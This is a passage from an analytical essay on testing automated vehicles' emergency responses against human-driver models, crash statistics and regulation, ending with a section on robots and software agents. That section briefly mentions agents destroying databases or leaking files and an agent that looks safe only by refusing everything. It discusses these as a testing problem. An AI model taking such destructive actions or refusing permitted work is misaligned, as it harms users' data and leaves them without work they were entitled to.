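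The original model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the events, so it seemed less competent than it was supposed to be. The second model seemed too careful. It generally braked much earlier than the drivers, perhaps because it reacted too readily to small sideways movements.

The three crashes are weaker evidence than they look, because the sample included only near-crashes, so every driver in it had avoided a collision. If drivers avoid a collision in 92% of such situations, and a new driver from the same population faced each of the 38 events, we would expect about three crashes. The late braking is better evidence, although drivers who braked unusually early may also be more common among those who avoided a collision.

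Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models "need to be substantially improved" before regulators rely on them, and suggest making the response depend on urgency. Fixed delays of 0.4 and 0.75 s do not vary with urgency, whereas NIEON's response time changes with how quickly the evidence builds up.

### What the law asks for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the clearest legal standard. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

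The second aim resembles the average-driver standard, since it concerns total harm on the roads. The car that always hits the pedestrian at 9.2 m/s could meet this aim but fall well short of the first. British courts already use nearly the same phrase for human drivers, since careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. But a court applies that standard to one driver after the event, while an approval authority has to apply it to millions of future situations.

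The Act left the details to the safety principles. The government asked for evidence on those principles in 2025 and said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Current test methods may not meet its needs. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) point out that simulated tests mostly measure collision avoidance, which is only part of careful driving. They propose assessing driving behaviour in individual scenarios and overall, and continuing after a vehicle is on the road.

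The UN forum responsible for Regulation 157 has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. Extending the rules from motorway lanes to city streets makes it harder to choose a driver model, because a simulated driver that can only brake for other cars can't respond to a child between parked vehicles. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), working out which collisions a safe and competent driver could prevent is still an important research topic.

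In the United States, federal vehicle standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights, while the states have tested and licensed drivers. When an automated car drives badly, NHTSA relies mainly on investigations and recalls for safety defects, which don't require it to define a reference driver.

In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless car developers to complain that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, which it called "a functional insufficiency" (NHTSA, 2026). It noted that people who obstruct emergency services face fines and even jail, and threatened enforcement against developers who failed to deal with serious safety problems. NHTSA told developers which behaviour was unacceptable, but gave no general standard for how well their cars must drive.

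### The child in Santa Monica

How to judge the Santa Monica collision of January 2026 depends largely on whether the standard is an attentive driver or a careful one. Waymo's car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. In the company's model, a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

According to the NTSB, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into a side street. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one and ran between it and the large SUV in front of it. The police said the child crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, Axios reported in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

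Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much later the modelled human brakes than the car. If both brake at a constant 8 m/s², the car must have braked for about 3.2 m before it reached the child to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The human braked for only 1.2 m. The human therefore travelled 2 m further at 17 mph before braking, a delay of about 0.26 s.

This makes the 14 mph figure sensitive to small errors in the model. If the human responded 0.1 s sooner, the impact speed would fall to about 12 mph, and if the human responded 0.1 s later, it would rise to 16 mph. Waymo gave no margin of error. Even at 12 mph, the human would have hit the child at twice the speed that Waymo's car did, so Waymo's claim that its car responded better when starting from 17 mph is plausible.

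The result changes if the approach speed can vary. Assume, in addition, that the car began to brake 0.2 s after the child came into view. The child was then about 4.7 m ahead, and other approach speeds give these results:

| Driver | Approach speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph | Stops about 0.5 m short |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
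| Attentive human | 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | Stops about 0.4 m short |

An attentive human driving at 12 mph avoids a collision that the faster-reacting car has at 17 mph. The 0.2 s delay is a guess, but the result changes little for any delay up to 0.5 s. The car could have stopped from about 16 mph, and the human from 12 to 14 mph. The calculation also assumes that the child would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car. A slower car would have arrived later, so the child might have been further away or already across.

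The 25 mph row supports one defence of the car. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones while many people don't, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. Someone driving at 25 mph, the limit for that stretch of road, would not have had time to brake at all, so the Waymo car did well compared with drivers like that.

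The driver in the 12 mph row is closer to the one Koopman has in mind. He faults NIEON for covering only what happens once the child is visible. He makes a similar criticism of Zoox, another robotaxi company, whose car hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who saw someone park in a busy street might have slowed down or moved over.

It is hard to tell whether 17 mph was already a cautious speed. The car may have slowed because of the school or still been speeding up after the turn. At 17 mph, it would have left the adjacent 15 mph school zone about 1.6 s earlier, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give its speed inside that zone. Koopman also acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether the car had adapted to its surroundings.

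Video of the approach would help. Axios reported that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its recording, partly to show what the child was doing before coming into view. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video starting 30 seconds before contact, which would include the approach. It also asked how the cars identify school zones, choose a speed there and recognise groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply lists the questions, but the answers are blank.

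Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion from its investigation. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary and gives no probable cause. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and will also examine what the car did after the impact.

In June, Waymo (2026) announced a model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it describes as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" for avoiding collisions. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas Waymo says ReD simulates the whole process, including how the driver's understanding changes as events unfold.

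A model like this could in principle choose its own speed past a school, but only if the test starts well before a child appears. Its designers would also need to decide whose driving it learns from. If they fitted it to typical drivers in school zones, it might learn to drive past at 25 mph.

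## How a departure from human behaviour is tested

In the worked case of the pedestrian at 20 metres, a car given the best response brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.2 s and stops about 6 m short. Engineers could score this car by comparing its position with that of the recorded driver, who waited 1.0 s, braked at 4 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. After 1.5 s the driver had travelled 19.6 m and the car 13.3 m, so the car's error is 6.3 m. A second car that waits 1.2 s and brakes as weakly as the driver has an error of only 0.3 m, although it hits the pedestrian even faster than the driver did, at 12.2 m/s.

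Any score for closeness to a recording is perfect when the car does what the person did, so it penalises improvements as well as mistakes. More recordings of the same kind don't fix this. Similarity is still worth measuring in ordinary driving, where other people need to predict what the car will do. But a test of an improvement has to measure whether the car hit anyone, how fast it was going, and who else got hurt. Paired-scene tests help somewhat, because they show whether a model reacts to an added hazard at all.

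### Staged conflicts

Before Waymo removes the human driver in a new area, it tests its cars' emergency responses on thousands of simulated conflicts in which another road user does something surprising. According to Kusano and colleagues, the scenarios come from police crash records, videos of human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own test driving, and a systematic list of ways two road users can meet. Staff act out many of them on a test track, using dummies where a person would be at risk. Engineers can then make a safely staged encounter dangerous by changing the other vehicle's speed or position in the simulator.

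The company used over 13,000 test scenarios for the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, and 48% of them included a pedestrian or cyclist. Pedestrian crowds were about 50 times more common in San Francisco than in the Phoenix suburbs where the service began. The engineers therefore added scenes in which someone breaks away from a crowd, and one where a person jumps out of the back of a delivery truck.

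The car has to match or beat NIEON, Waymo's model of a driver who never looks away, in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts. It also has to do so across all conflicts with vehicles and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo compares the numbers of collisions and "serious injury events". A collision between vehicles is a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians and cyclists, but 1.5% for children, because a car's front hits a child higher on the body.

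Waymo also makes the standard stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists by shortening the fixed part of NIEON's response time. If that part were 0.2 s shorter, the model driver would start braking 2.7 m earlier at 30 mph, and the car would have to perform at least as well.

Scenarios in which NIEON always avoids a collision, or never does, can't separate a good response from a poor one. Kusano and colleagues check for this by making NIEON respond more slowly and more quickly. If its failure rate in a group of scenarios hardly changes, they add more scenarios to that group. They also run about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, and require the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do.

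Passing is good evidence that a car handles familiar kinds of conflict at least as well as an attentive driver. It isn't evidence that every manoeuvre is as good, because the test compares totals for groups of scenarios. If NIEON crashes in 20 of 100 scenarios and the car in 18, the car passes, even if NIEON avoids 8 of those 18 crashes. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they happen, so the results don't predict a crash rate. And the scenario library will always have gaps. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which the safety driver had taken over, 106 were of a kind the library hadn't covered.

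If a car stops in time and a driver who had no part in the original conflict then runs into it, the test doesn't count that crash. This is the test's most problematic omission for a car that brakes earlier or harder than people do.

Even the collision count can be misleading. One software release braked early and hard for crossing pedestrians, whereas the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions as a result, but Waymo judged its behaviour more cautious and went ahead because it still met the standard. That may well have been right, but it was the developer's own judgement, and the published results show only that the car passed, not the margin in any group.

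### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also run its software through the fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, used to test NIEON. John Scanlon and others at the company reconstructed the crashes and reported in 2022 that the software prevented 75% of them and 93% of the serious injury risk. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and 84% of the risk. The difference in crashes prevented is one in eight, in a small set from one suburb, and the software has changed a great deal since.

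A replay like this puts the machine and the model driver in the same situation, which road statistics don't do. But the set contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so a replay can't reveal new harm. Suppose a new response prevents 75 of every 100 crashes that people have, but causes 50 new ones in situations that people handle without trouble. The replay would show a 75% reduction, when the true reduction is 25%. A fair test also needs plenty of recordings in which nothing went wrong.

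### How the other drivers react

Recorded drivers can't react to a simulated car, which may have inflated the number of failures in Lu and colleagues' tests. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, when they counted contacts over 6.1 million miles of mostly supervised driving around Phoenix. They simulated what the car would have done without intervention each time a safety driver took over. Of the 47 contacts they reported, 18 were real and 29 happened only in simulation.

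Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The safety driver takes over and drives on. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the car behind hits it because it repeats its recorded movements. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the recorded movements with a model of how people respond.

The test result can depend on how the driver behind is assumed to respond. If a car brakes from 13.4 m/s at 8 m/s², and a driver 20 m behind at the same speed brakes at 6 m/s², the two cars don't touch as long as that driver responds within 1.2 s.

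| Simulated driver behind | Runs that end in a collision |
| --- | --- |
| Repeats the recording and never brakes | All |
| Always responds after 1.06 s | None |
| Varies, and takes longer than 1.2 s in 30% of runs | 30% |

Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single response each time, and say they chose them for simplicity. These models are a poor choice for judging hard braking, because the following drivers who will hit the car are the minority who react slowly.

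### A test by outsiders

Waymo designs, runs and marks its own tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried out a test that an outside body could run without access to the car's software, rather like a driving test. The group, based mainly at the University of Michigan, tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, mostly in a simulated copy of the university's test track.

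The program faced 783 cases covering 14 skills, three times each. One collision in any run meant failing that skill, and it passed 6 of the 14. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Runs | Collisions | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car cuts in | 108 | 0 | Braked within 0.1 s |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 150 | 0 | Braked after 0.6 to 1.5 s |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 99 | 78 | When it braked, did so after 1.0 to 3.1 s, usually too gently |
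| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 153 | 109 | Never steered |
| Oncoming car turns left across its path | 297 | 165 | In 102 of the collisions, braked after 1.8 to 3.2 s or not at all |
| Car joins a roundabout | 222 | 102 | Usually reacted within 1.5 s, but braked at 0.5 m/s² or less |

The simulator gave the program everyone's exact position, so poor vision can't explain the slow responses. The same software reacted almost at once to a car cutting in but took up to three seconds to react to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so a fast reaction in one kind of emergency doesn't show that it will react fast in another.

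Avoiding a collision didn't always mean responding well. In 15 of the 21 runs in which the car missed the pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it simply got past first. In the roundabout, six collisions happened because the car braked when it should have kept going. It had already passed the point where the paths crossed, but it slowed almost to a stop and the car behind hit it.

Liu and colleagues excluded cases where braking could not have prevented a collision, assuming a maximum deceleration of 7.06 m/s² on a dry road. This is reasonable for a pass mark, but it means a system gets no credit in this part of the test for hitting someone at 5 mph when a human driver would have hit them at 25 mph.

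The real-track tests were a demonstration. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child running out, five times each, at about 20 mph, and passed all ten tests. A car that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so five passes out of five in either scenario are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Track tests use real brakes and sensors, so they are good for checking a simulator, but few people can afford to run enough of them to establish a failure rate.

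Liu and colleagues also had Autoware drive about 3,500 simulated laps among other traffic, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier account of the same simulator, reports 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. In proportional terms, more than half of the difference between those two ratios comes from the human rate used for comparison, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. Autoware fails by a wide margin either way, but a baseline change that large could reverse the result for a car about as safe as a human driver.

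### Crashes per mile

Only driving on real roads includes everything that simulations leave out. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published by Waymo's own researchers in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results: 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is based on only a couple of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 99%.

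Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, the results depend strongly on the type of crash:

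| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, which brings back the worry that sudden braking surprises the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, the insurers' research institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Their braking may still cause some of the crashes in which they are hit from behind, but it hasn't made such crashes more common than they are for human drivers.

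*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all operators, because comparing how often cars hit and are hit requires no mileage data. Jang estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were hit (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a human ratio of 1. The IIHS rates give a similar ratio of 0.15 for Waymo, based on a 91% fall in crashes where its cars hit another vehicle and a 40% fall in those where they were hit.

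### What the comparisons leave open

Waymo pays for most of the research on its own safety, and the independent studies still rely on the mileage it reports. Teoh and colleagues used public crash records, but they could compare rates only for Waymo because no other operator published enough mileage. They counted 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if the human rate is exact. Collision Repair Mag reports that the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, but that figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had around two crashes.

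Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because driverless operators have had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report crashes at all. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, the vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes. When Jang used a language model to make a similar judgement, the share of yes or maybe answers on comparable reports was 27%, against 22%. If the IIHS count for Waymo were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%.

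The companies also write the reports themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. Jang's model, given only the written accounts, identified it as the striking vehicle in 7 of them. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger to injure, and Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash hurts someone.

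Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with a crash rate for human drivers is a common mistake that has a larger effect. Official statistics often give the number of crashes, whereas a fleet operator counts its own vehicles that crashed, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so this mistake would make a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver look roughly 75% worse.

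These studies use the average driver as the human benchmark. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The effect of newer cars is easier to isolate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study with data from 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models with driver assistance, so better cars explain little of the gap.

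Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The human figures come from the same cities, so the comparison is fair there, but it doesn't show how the cars would do on a snowy country road.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are too rare for any of these records to settle. If people die at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is $e^{-rm}$. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance has to be at most 5% at the human rate:

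$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is the US figure for 2013, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used in a 2016 calculation at the research organisation RAND. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers, rather than no worse, would take around 6 billion miles.

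Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the driverless reports up to the end of 2024. This is weak evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, who would have a 58% chance of covering the 50 million miles Waymo drove in that period without a death. The company's 271.3 million miles are close to the threshold, but its published total combines deaths with serious injuries, so we can't assume that all those miles were free of deaths.

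### One manoeuvre inside a good record

A fleet's overall crash record can't show whether a particular emergency manoeuvre is a good idea, even over a billion miles, because improvements elsewhere can hide the crashes it causes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over the same distance, and the fleet avoids 80 of them by slowing down near parked cars. If its new way of swerving causes 3 crashes that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the fleet still has 77% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

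In Waymo's own figures, the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off was 82% below the human rate overall. For head-on crashes, however, the count was 9 against an expected 13, and the interval runs from about a third of the human rate to 1.3 times it. Responding to an oncoming car that drifts across the line was the hardest problem in Johnson and colleagues' simulator, and it isn't yet clear from the road data whether Waymo's cars do this better than people.

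Rare manoeuvres also produce little data. If a car meets an emergency every 100,000 km and swerves in one out of a hundred emergencies, Waymo's whole driverless mileage would include about 44 swerves. Even if none of them injured anyone, the true risk of injury could be as high as 7% per swerve. The mileage also combines many software versions, and only the miles driven since the manoeuvre was added count towards testing it.

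A better test runs the old and new software on the same situations, including ones that only look like emergencies, and varies how fast following drivers respond. It counts both the injuries the change prevents and those it causes. In the earlier example of automatic braking with ten false stops for each real emergency, the change did more harm than good if more than 2% of false stops seriously injured someone. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 150 independent false stops with no serious injury. All of these can be run in simulation, and some on a track.

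### Releasing a change gradually

Faults that the tests missed will appear on the road, so companies limit how many people those faults can affect. In early 2020, only 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides around Phoenix had nobody at the wheel. The company starts in a small area under easy conditions and adds harder streets as results come in.

This limits the damage from a bad release more reliably than it detects one. Waymo's cars now have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A release that doubled the rate would cause about 13 in 10 million miles, instead of the expected 7. If the company stopped any release that reached 12 injury crashes within that distance, it would catch the bad one about seven times in ten and stop one that left the rate unchanged about one time in 25.

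Waymo drove roughly 17 million driverless miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a tenth of the fleet would take about six months to drive 10 million miles. The whole fleet would take less than three weeks, but every passenger would be exposed to any fault in the new behaviour. Engineers can get an earlier warning from near misses and sudden braking, which happen far more often than injuries, provided they have checked that these events correlate with real crashes.

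### Robots and software agents

For robots, the closest equivalent to a staged conflict is a staged fault, such as the slips and disturbances that Liufu and colleagues used. They ran only ten trials per condition, which was enough to show that one method beat another, but even ten trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. A counterpart to NIEON would be a tested model of how quickly a careful person would let go of a load or step back when someone walks into their path, and there appears to be none. Without one, engineers can show that a new robot recovers better than the old robot, but not that it responds better than a person.

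Software agents are easier to test in one important way, because engineers can restore a copy of a database and run the same emergency thousands of times. Wang and colleagues also pair each incident replay with a matching version without the hazard, which avoids the main weakness of replayed fatal crashes. An agent that refuses to do anything would look safe when the hazard is present, but the matching version would reveal that it is useless.

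Repeating the same tests can give false confidence, though. Showing that an agent makes a destructive mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 risky situations takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Running 108 reconstructed incidents 278 times each produces about 30,000 runs, but they aren't independent because they cover only 108 different situations.

Gradual release works well for agents too. A company can give a new version to 1% of its users, or have it propose commands for a while without running them and compare those commands with what the current version does. Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is more useful for agents than for cars, because the company can often restore the damaged files as well.

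The most important figure missing for software agents is a measure of use, comparable to miles driven for cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents with self-driving cars by the 23.4 million miles they drove in California over four years, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate is rough because the incidents were not limited to California. Nobody appears to publish how many commands software agents run, or how many of those could destroy something, so the 207 cases of damaged or leaked files described earlier could reflect a very high rate of mistakes or a very low one.

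There also seem to be no figures for how often human engineers accidentally delete live databases per thousand risky commands, so there is no human baseline for agents. US regulators require driverless car companies to report their crashes, but a company whose agent wipes a customer's data generally has no comparable duty to report it publicly. The known incidents are therefore mostly the ones that someone chose to write about.
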